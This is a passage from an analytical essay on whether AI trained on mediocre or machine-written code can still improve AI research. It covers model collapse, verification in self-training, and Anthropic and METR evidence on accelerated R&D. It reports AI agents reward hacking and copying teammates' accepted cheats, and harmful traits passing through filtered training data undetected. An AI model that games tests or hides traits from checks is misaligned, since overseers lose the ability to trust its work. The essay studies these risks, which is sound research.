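### Making the score harder to fool

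Besides running tests, developers can have another model review the code. Cursor, for example, included good engineering practice in the score when it trained Composer 2. An AI reviewer can flag 30 copies of a function even if all of them work. But the reviewer may miss the same flaws as the programmer, and a model trained on its reviews for long enough could learn to write code that only looks well designed.

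Reviews may also fail to stop cheating from spreading among agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to look at, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

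These agents learned from what they saw during a task, whereas reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. That training would make a rejected cheat with a low score less likely, so the experiments do not show that AI reviewers are useless for it. They do suggest that a team of research agents should hide rejected cheats from its other members, because labelling a cheat "rejected" offers little protection.

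Developers could also train on detailed criteria from maintainers, like those in FrontierCode. At 40 hours per task, 10,000 tasks would take 400,000 hours of expert work. At $100 an hour, that would cost $40 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. The harder problem is that a model could learn to satisfy the written criteria while neglecting qualities the maintainers hadn't thought to include. To detect this, developers would need to keep some tasks and reviewers out of training.

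Developers could also make design affect test results by using longer tasks. For example, an agent might build a small online shop and then receive ten requests for new features that it didn't know about at the start. With a fixed amount of computing time, it might finish nine of them if its design is clean, but only four if its code contains 30 copies of every function. If the score depends on how many features work at the end, reinforcement learning favors the cleaner design, even though no test checks the structure of the code.

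This seems the most promising reply, because it rewards good design for its practical benefits and does not depend on anyone's taste. But it takes a lot of computation. If each of the eleven stages takes as much as an ordinary exercise, eight attempts take as much as 88 exercises and produce only eight scores. It is also hard to tell from the scores which early decision caused a later failure, so the model may need many such groups of attempts to learn good design.

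The later requests have to resemble the changes real users ask for, or the model will learn to prepare for the wrong changes. Some designs also work well for years before a company outgrows them, and an exercise lasting a few days would not reveal this.

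## Training models on code written by models

The objection's fourth premise, the decay claim, is that faults accumulate once models train on earlier models' code, as in Heusser's photocopier comparison. This effect does occur, even in a model with only two numbers.

### A bell curve that learns from itself

Suppose some measurements follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance, or spread, of 1. Take 100 of them and fit a new bell curve, using their average as its mean and their average squared distance from that mean as its variance. Then draw 100 samples from the new curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat.

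Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the expected variance of each fitted curve is 99/100 of the one before. After 100 rounds it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37% of the original. A few runs with a large variance hold this average up, and a typical run ends at about 13%. The center also wanders. After 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 standard deviations from where it started, and nothing pulls it back, because only the first round uses real measurements.

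Rare programming techniques are the easiest to lose. A technique that appears in one program in 1,000 is missing from about 90% of samples of 100 programs. A model that learned only from a sample without the technique could not pass it on.

In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this kind of decline "model collapse", and they published their results in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each model on the output of the one before. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) describes their result as a loss of the rare cases in the original data over repeated rounds.

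### Keeping the old data

The outcome changes if each round adds new samples to the old ones instead of replacing them. In the second round, the fit uses the 100 original measurements and 100 generated samples. By the hundredth round, the new samples are only 1% of the total, so their random errors hardly matter. In round n, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of

1 − 1/(100n²).

The product of these factors over infinitely many rounds is 0.984, so the curve keeps 98.4% of its variance. The center typically ends up about 0.13 standard deviations from the true mean instead of 0.8.

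The reason is that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, about 1.64, instead of growing without limit. Dey and Donoho (2024) argue in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that the same number applies to a wide range of statistical models. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) also found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models did not collapse when trained on an accumulating mixture of real and generated data.

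The original data still shrink to 1% of the mixture after 100 rounds. The position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) therefore argues that collapse is not inevitable when the share of real data falls.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that the harm generally persists unless the share of generated data shrinks to almost nothing. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the paper compared a mixture of real and generated data with an equal amount of entirely real data. In the bell-curve example, 10,000 accumulated samples locate the center slightly less well than the original 100 measurements, while 10,000 real measurements would locate it ten times as precisely. Unchecked generated data don't necessarily ruin a model, but they are a poor substitute for real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) adds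 that some models collapse severely even when the data accumulate.

Developers of coding models can keep their archives of older human code, so their situation is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. But the archives contain no examples of a library released last month, and AI may write most of the early code that uses it.

### What happened when models trained on their own programs

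*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested four small coding models by repeatedly training each on its own programs. In each of five rounds, a model wrote a pool of programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. The study compared accepting everything with two kinds of check. One used fixed rules, which tested either that a program compiled or that it was long enough and not too repetitive. The other used the model's own scores for its programs. The table shows the share of HumanEval exercises each model solved at the start and after five rounds. For each kind of check, it gives results for the better-performing version.

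| Model | Start | No check | Fixed rule | Model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 18.9% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 31.7% | 12.8% | 10.4% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 45.1% | 4.9% | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| Code Llama-7B | 32.8% | 17.7% | 18.9% | 16.5% |

Every model got much worse, whichever check it used. Song and colleagues conclude that a stable loop needs checks from outside the model. Their results don't show that outside checks are enough, or even that the ones they tried work better than a model's own scores. On this test, the model's own scores did better for three of the four models. None of the checks could determine whether a program solved its task.

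Their description of checking as a change in the training data explains why this matters. If a model writes program c with probability p(c), and the check accepts it with probability r(c), the next model learns from

q(c) = p(c) · r(c) / Z,

where Z is the share of all programs that the check accepts. Suppose that 30% of a model's programs are correct, 50% compile but give wrong answers, and 20% don't compile.

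| Check | Correct | Compiles but wrong | Does not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Does it compile? | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Does it pass a complete set of tests? | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A reviewer that accepts 90% of everything | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The compile check removes the most obvious failures, but most of the programs it keeps are still wrong. Similarly, with Qwen2.5-Coder, the check had increased the share of runnable training programs from 33% to 90% by the fifth round, but the model's HumanEval score had fallen by more than three quarters.

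The reviewer in the last row has no effect because it treats every program alike. Song and colleagues prove that a model's review of its own code becomes equivalent to no review once it reaches this state. In their clearest example, the model's approval scores rose while its programs got worse.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research, trained ten generations of a half-billion-parameter model, each on Python code written by the previous one. The researchers then measured how poorly a model trained on the original data predicted each generation's programs. The average prediction error and its variance both rose, so the later programs were drifting away from the original data. The researchers warn that such models might write more vulnerabilities or detect fewer, but they measured neither.

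### What changes when tests select the programs

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) used a much better check by running the programs against tests. In each of five rounds, Gemma 2 2B, a small general-purpose model from Google, wrote up to 32 programs for each of 374 Python problems from the MBPP set, then trained on the results. In one version, the model trained on everything it had written, and in another only on programs that passed the tests. In a third, it also trained on answers to the problems it had failed, which the original model produced when given many more attempts at each.

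| Training | New problems solved in one attempt | Training problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 69.8% |
| All programs | 19.4% | 39.6% |
| Only programs that passed | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| Programs that passed, plus additional answers | 32.8% | 84.0% |

The model improved on new problems when tests were used to check its programs, but without that check it got worse and its programs became less varied. Fine-tuning on the human-written solutions instead gave a score of 25.8%, slightly below the starting score, perhaps because there were so few of them. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites other cases in which training on checked machine-written data worked better than training on a full human-written collection.

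The last column shows a limit similar to the one Yue and colleagues found in reinforcement learning. Selecting the model's successes for training made them more frequent but didn't increase the number of training problems it could solve at all. The additional answers did increase that number, even in a variant where half of them were wrong.

Amin and colleagues also prove that this kind of loop can reach any desired accuracy even if most of the outside data are bad. Suppose that in each round an outside source solves only a tenth of the problems the model still gets wrong. The share left unsolved falls to 90%, then 81%, then 73%, and is below 1% after 44 rounds. Their theorem, which also allows for wrong answers in the training data, almost guarantees 99% accuracy within 74 rounds.

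The theorem directly answers the worry about mediocre human code, but only under strong assumptions. The check must never be wrong, the model must learn its training data perfectly, and the outside source must keep solving a tenth of the remaining problems even when only the hardest are left. The theorem also covers only the problems used in training.

### How good the check has to be

An unreliable check can still help, as long as it accepts correct programs more often than incorrect ones. If a model is right 30% of the time and the check accepts correct programs at twice the rate of incorrect ones, the odds of a correct program start at 3 to 7 and double with each round of training on the accepted programs. The share of correct programs rises to 46% after one round, 63% after two and 93% after five. This calculation ignores the random losses in the bell-curve example, which larger samples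 reduce.

The same calculation applies separately to each kind of fault. Suppose that 5% of programs are open to SQL injection. If the check includes an attack and accepts vulnerable programs half as often as safe ones, the vulnerable share falls to about 0.2% in five rounds. If the check includes only ordinary log-ins, it accepts both equally and the share stays at 5%. If vulnerable programs are a little shorter and the check accepts them 10% more often for that reason, their share grows to 26% after 20 rounds. For faults that become more common in this way, the decay claim can be right even while test scores improve.

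*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out where repeated training with a biased checker ends. The trained model moves toward the answers the checker favors, which may differ from the correct ones. Suppose the right answer is 10, the checker favors 11, and each round moves the trained model halfway toward 11. A model that starts at 14 goes to 12.5, then 11.75, and approaches 11, so it ends up much better than it began. A model that starts at 9 goes to 10, then 10.5 and 10.75, so it improves at first and then loses what it gained.

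They saw the early gains in an experiment with handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then for 40 rounds on its own best output, as judged by a checker trained on 60,000 real images. On a standard measure of image error, the generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Checkers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and some eventually made the generator worse. So the generator was learning indirectly from the real images used to train its checker.

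The amount of data also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that a model improved and then declined when it trained on the same number of selected answers each round, but mostly kept improving when that number increased.

Tests can check code without examples of good code, because running a program produces a result that no person had to supply. But someone has to choose the tests, and a training loop that relies on them will settle on programs that pass, even if they have other faults.

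### How much public code AI writes

Developers control deliberate loops like these, but machine-written code can also enter training data because people publish it. There is no single reliable figure for the amount of such code, partly because studies count different things.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2025) estimated AI use from the code of developers on GitHub. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) gives that estimate as 29 to 30% of the Python functions written by US contributors at the end of 2024. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million projects for traces that agents leave in commits (saved sets of changes). The most recent figures come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

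| Date | What counts as AI-written | Share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Python functions by US contributors | 29–30% |
| December 2025 | Commits with a visible trace of AI, in projects with at least one | 1.6% |
| March 2026 | The same | 6.7% |
| March 2026 | GitHub pull requests that began with an agent's draft | 17% |
| September 2026 | The same | Over 40% |

The low figures for commits are a minimum, since many tools leave no trace. For instance, a search for Claude Code's own account found only 28,154 of the 850,157 commits that Khosravani and Mockus linked to the tool using all their methods. The high figure for pull requests includes drafts that people may edit or reject, so it doesn't measure the share of finished code. But AI's share of code is clearly rising, and so is the total amount of code. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, monthly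 commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion.

The evidence on quality is more favorable to AI than the decay claim suggests. Khosravani and Mockus found that people later undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. People also undid commits by another agent, Aider, less often than human ones (0.17% against 0.90%), but undid those by a third, OpenHands, more often (1.38% against 1.03%). When people fixed a bug in a file, an agent had made the previous change to that file only 33 to 56% as often as the agents' overall share of commits would predict.

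These measures are indirect. They miss bugs nobody has noticed, and the second leaves out bugs that an agent made and then fixed. It might also make the agents look better than they are if it includes fixes made before a project adopted them. In 18 of 20 projects that adopted Claude Code, bug fixes became a larger share of all commits, which could mean either that there were more bugs or that the agent was good at fixing them. Like the other measures, this share doesn't show how well the code is designed.

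Still, published AI code differs greatly from the data in the collapse experiments. Developers have usually run it, and other people have often reviewed it, before it becomes part of a project. This filtering is imperfect, but it makes training on published AI code more like training on tested programs than on everything a model writes. As agents produce more code than people can read, AI increasingly reviews it too, and may miss the same flaws as the AI that wrote it.

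### Zenil's proof that self-training must fail

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, offers a mathematical argument that self-training cannot lead to a singularity. He describes the training data in each round as a mixture,

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q,

where P is the distribution of real data, Q is what the current model produces, and α is the share of fresh real data. If α stays above zero and the model can learn the mixture perfectly, the model converges on P. If α is zero, each round loses some variety, as the bell curve did. The model also can't recover anything it has forgotten about P by studying its own output, for the same reason that a person can't restore a missing page by rereading the rest of the book.

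In the remaining case, α shrinks toward zero. The real data then pull the model back less and less, and the model's center drifts, limited only by the range of possible values. Zenil argues that a singularity requires this case because an AI that improves itself must eventually depend mostly on its own output.

The drift result assumes that every round adds about the same amount of random error. When data accumulate, the share of real data still shrinks toward zero, but the error added in each round does too, so the bell curve stabilizes. A falling share of human data is therefore not enough to cause collapse.

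The proof measures success by closeness to P, which is a more basic problem for the objection. For a coding model, P includes programmers' mistakes, so a model that stopped making them would move away from P and count as worse. The proof shows that a model in a closed loop cannot learn more about human code, but a model could write better programs without learning more about human code.

The proof also assumes a closed loop, and running a program opens it. Zenil accepts this and limits his result to systems whose standard of truth is not "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment". He contrasts a language model that predicts a script's output with a system that runs the script. Coding agents run scripts all the time, so much of their training falls outside the proof.

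He insists that a check must be perfect, because he expects a model to exploit any flaw. That seems too strong, since Yi and colleagues' work suggests that a slightly biased check can still improve a model, although not endlessly. His argument applies best to work that no program can judge, such as choosing a design or deciding which research question matters. The judge of such work is often another learned model, which may decline along with the model it judges.

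### Traits that pass through a filter

All these checks examine programs one at a time. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that show no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". When they fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, the student sometimes became enthusiastic about cats too.

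Cloud and colleagues also saw such transfer when the teacher wrote code. If a teacher had a harmful trait instead of a fondness for cats, its programs might pass every test and security scan and still transfer the trait to the student. This would be harder to detect than the insecure code that made GPT-4o hostile, whose flaws a reviewer could have found.

It isn't clear how often this would happen in practice. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, so a company that pretrained each new model from scratch might avoid it. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. The effect appeared reliably in models that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune, but OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method, so outsiders can't easily test the LoRA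 explanation on those models. Developers who want to catch such traits have to test the student's behavior as well as its training data.

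## Does building better AI need better code? The record of the AI companies

The objection's fifth premise is that an AI cannot build a better AI without writing better code. Human researchers are a counterexample. The people who train language models today are probably not much better programmers than those who trained GPT-2 in 2019, yet their models are far better. Today's researchers have more chips, better data and the results of many earlier experiments.

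Writing code is only one step in improving a model. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a model learns more when easy programs come first in its training data. After choosing this question, she has to write code that reorders the data, train a small model, and judge whether the result means anything. If choosing takes one day, coding two, training two and judging one, an AI that did the coding instantly would cut the work from six days to four. Her research would go 1.5 times faster even if the AI's code were no better than hers.

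### What bad code does to an experiment

Researchers often need experimental code only briefly. They can delete it if the idea fails, and an engineer may rewrite it for the main training system if the idea works. A clumsy script produces the same model as an elegant one if both perform the same calculations on the same data. Badly named variables and copied blocks of code therefore do little harm in an experiment run only once.

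Hidden errors are more serious because they can change the result. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas, ten of which would improve its models. With correct code, it recognizes eight of the ten good ideas and mistakes 5% of the bad ones for good. But if a fifth of the experiments have a bug that makes their results no better than a coin toss, the company mistakes more bad ideas for good ones.

| Experiments | Promising results | Real improvements among them |
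|---|---|---|
| 100 with correct code | 12.5 | 8 |
| 100, a fifth of them with the bug | 20 | 7.4 |
| 500, a fifth of them with the bug | 100 | 37 |

The bug hides few good ideas, but it nearly triples the number of false leads, from 4.5 to 12.6. Researchers could catch most of these by repeating the promising experiments with new code, though this would take time and computing power. If AI lets the company test five times as many ideas, then even with the bug it finds far more real improvements than it did with correct code. This assumes that the company has enough chips to run 500 experiments and that the additional ideas are as good as the original ones.

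Repeating an experiment doesn't help if every run relies on the same faulty program. For example, a scoring program might count any answer above a certain length as wrong, and every run would then favor models that answer briefly. Copies of one AI model might also make the same error each time they rewrite the program.

The main training system lasts much longer than an experiment, and many people depend on it, so faults there can hold up a lot of research. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

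### What Anthropic reports about Claude's code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines measure quantity, not quality, so eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. For example, an agent could raise the line count without doing anything useful by copying a log-in function into 30 pages.

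In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) considers what eight times as much code means for research. He argues that if each line is as useful and concise as before, standard economic models all predict that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His assumption about the value of each line is also close to the point in dispute, since repetitive, faulty code would be worth less per line.

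Anthropic's evidence on code quality is mostly staff opinion. Many employees believed Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and "roughly at parity" by June 2026, though not everyone agreed. Anthropic expected it to be better within a year. A blind comparison, like the one in which project maintainers reviewed repairs without knowing who had written them, would be stronger evidence.

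If the employees are right, Claude's code is as good as that of Anthropic's engineers, which is much better than the code in a typical GitHub project. This is evidence against the idea that a model can't write better code than the average author it learned from. But it doesn't show what Claude can do unaided, because engineers direct it and review its changes before merging them.

Claude also completes more tasks without correction. On the most open-ended ones, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, so the two may have shared blind spots. The mix of tasks also changes over time, which can raise or lower the rate.

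Reviewing all this code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had let through and that later caused incidents on claude.ai. Poor code could therefore slow research by taking up reviewers' time, or cause more failures if a company reviewed less of it.

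Better code helps AI research most directly when it makes training faster. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

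The comparison with people and earlier models is more informative than the number 52, because the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is. Anthropic says the number doesn't represent the speedup of real training. Engineers have already spent years optimizing the systems that train leading models, which presumably leaves less to gain. Still, the code is better than a skilled person's in a way that matters for AI research.

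### Whether Claude can choose experiments too

A model might also improve AI by having better ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

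The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic releases. The agents may have found methods that suited the small test better than the general problem.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could decide what to do next in a research session. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A judge model that could see how the session ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

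The models' judgment is therefore improving, but this test doesn't show that it matches a good researcher's. Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research even if this gap remained, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. People could choose the research directions while Claude did the rest.

### METR's outside measurement

These figures describe individual tasks, which can get faster without much effect on the company's overall progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures that progress more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models. They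 did not test the company's unreleased models themselves.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used. METR estimated that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

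Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the confidence interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models to include. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Most of the METR team used additional, non-public evidence to settle on roughly a doubling.

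When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures understate how fast it was improving, which would make the recent change look too large. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case including them could make Anthropic's acceleration look too small.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, that implies it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI played a significant part in late 2025. One researcher METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

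Another researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they try far more ideas now that they have AI. This kind of gain, as in the example with 500 experiments, requires code that usually works, but the code doesn't have to be better than what a person would have written.

The timing also counts against the fifth premise. The acceleration began around October 2025, when many Anthropic employees still considered Claude's code worse than their colleagues'. Even in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 49% on FrontierCode's test of whether maintainers would accept its changes. Anthropic seems to have sped up its research before Claude generally wrote better code than its engineers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because other factors contributed to the acceleration at first and Claude was already better than people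 at making some training code run faster.

People were also still doing essential work. METR concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon. METR's results therefore show that people with AI can build better models faster, but not that AI could do so alone.

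METR saw no bottleneck in computing power or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If hidden faults in AI-written code were already increasingly slowing Anthropic's research, an investigation like this might have found signs of it. But such a slowdown could take more than a year to show, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. It also redacted most of the other evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the case.

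In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version of the report was less definite, and that METR used its figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic's public account seems to have been too cautious about the acceleration in this case, even though the company was preparing to sell shares and might have been expected to exaggerate it.

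### From doubled progress to ten times the labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it may have increased effective research labor by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates a roughly tenfold increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from the idea that a model's capabilities depend on effective compute, the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

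growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose training compute and algorithms each normally contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of the original growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it comes from AI.

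Next, she assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute).

If experiment compute grows only at its usual rate, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labor and tripling it takes nine times as much, so the range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Each new one takes more work to find, so the contribution from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, the required increase would be about 10 times, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible. She compares this to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would have to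 coordinate their work.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees gave a similar figure, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. So the agreement between 10 and 12 adds little support to Cotra's calculation.

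A more serious problem is that experiment compute may have grown faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more computing power as well. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the chips used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

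rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 puts AI's share of the acceleration at only 44%.

The same assumption lowers Cotra's estimate. If labor and experiment compute both triple, the rate of algorithmic progress triples, so the labor needed at the start would be 2 to 3 times the old amount instead of 4 to 9. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much computing power it added to its experiments. Tadepalli infers it from what would make sense for the company, but Anthropic may have been unable to get enough chips or unwilling to take them from its customers.

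AI arguably still caused the whole increase if the company added the chips only because AI had produced more ideas to test. But a software intelligence explosion, by definition, has to happen with a fixed stock of chips, so an acceleration that required more chips would be weaker evidence that one is possible.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's published estimate compares the average pace before and after October 2025. That comparison fits both a single lasting increase and a pace that was still rising. The acceleration would compound only if the pace kept rising with each generation of models.

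### The limits that skeptics name

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI has become central to developing AI, but expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential in hindsight. He argues that a runaway loop would need each model to bring a larger improvement than the last, but he expects more repetition and waste as companies use more agents and chips.

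One reason is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as the average surprise L that pretraining reduces, while a leading model has to do many things well at once. A change that improves its mathematics may make its writing worse. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of later training lies in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging other abilities. He thinks the best researchers are valuable mainly for their intuition and ability to manage this complexity, and less for writing programs.

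He also expects diminishing returns from additional agents. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. He argues that the agents will eventually have the same difficulty, because copies of similar models tend to try similar solutions. This is similar to Trammell's concern about parallelization.

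Lambert considers competition for resources a smaller obstacle. Research leaders will still decide which projects get computing time, and he doubts they would hand billions of dollars' worth of chips to AI systems to use entirely on their own.

METR's results do not settle the disagreement. Lambert expected rapid progress in 2026, and he agrees that better engineering permanently raises the rate at which companies can run experiments. A lasting increase in pace without further acceleration would fit his view. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which is some evidence against his view, but it looked only a year ahead.

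Lambert's argument doesn't depend on models having learned from bad human code. His most relevant point is that training systems are growing more complex, a problem that poorly written code would make worse. But he expects coding assistants to help people manage the technical problems of scaling up, and he thinks the harder problem is deciding what a model should improve at.

Salvaggio makes a related objection to METR's measurements. They rely on tests whose answers a computer can check, and he doubts that gains on such tests carry over to the other abilities a model needs to improve itself. METR shares part of this concern and limits its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks".

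As evidence, Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents had to design and run experiments without seeing the papers, and the human researchers graded their work. By his account, the agents managed the engineering but failed at nearly everything else. They made poor use of feedback and kept following approaches that had obviously stopped working.

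This is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection about bad code were right. The agents could do the programming, but their research judgment was poor. That weakness may well prevent AI from improving itself without people, but making the agents better programmers would not obviously fix it.

Human training data might still partly explain the agents' poor judgment. Reed's argument about missing records of how people work applies to research as well as business. Published papers usually present the experiments that succeeded and include little about the weeks researchers spent on failures, or how they knew when to give up. A model trained on papers would get few examples of those decisions, and cleaner code in the training data would not fill that gap.
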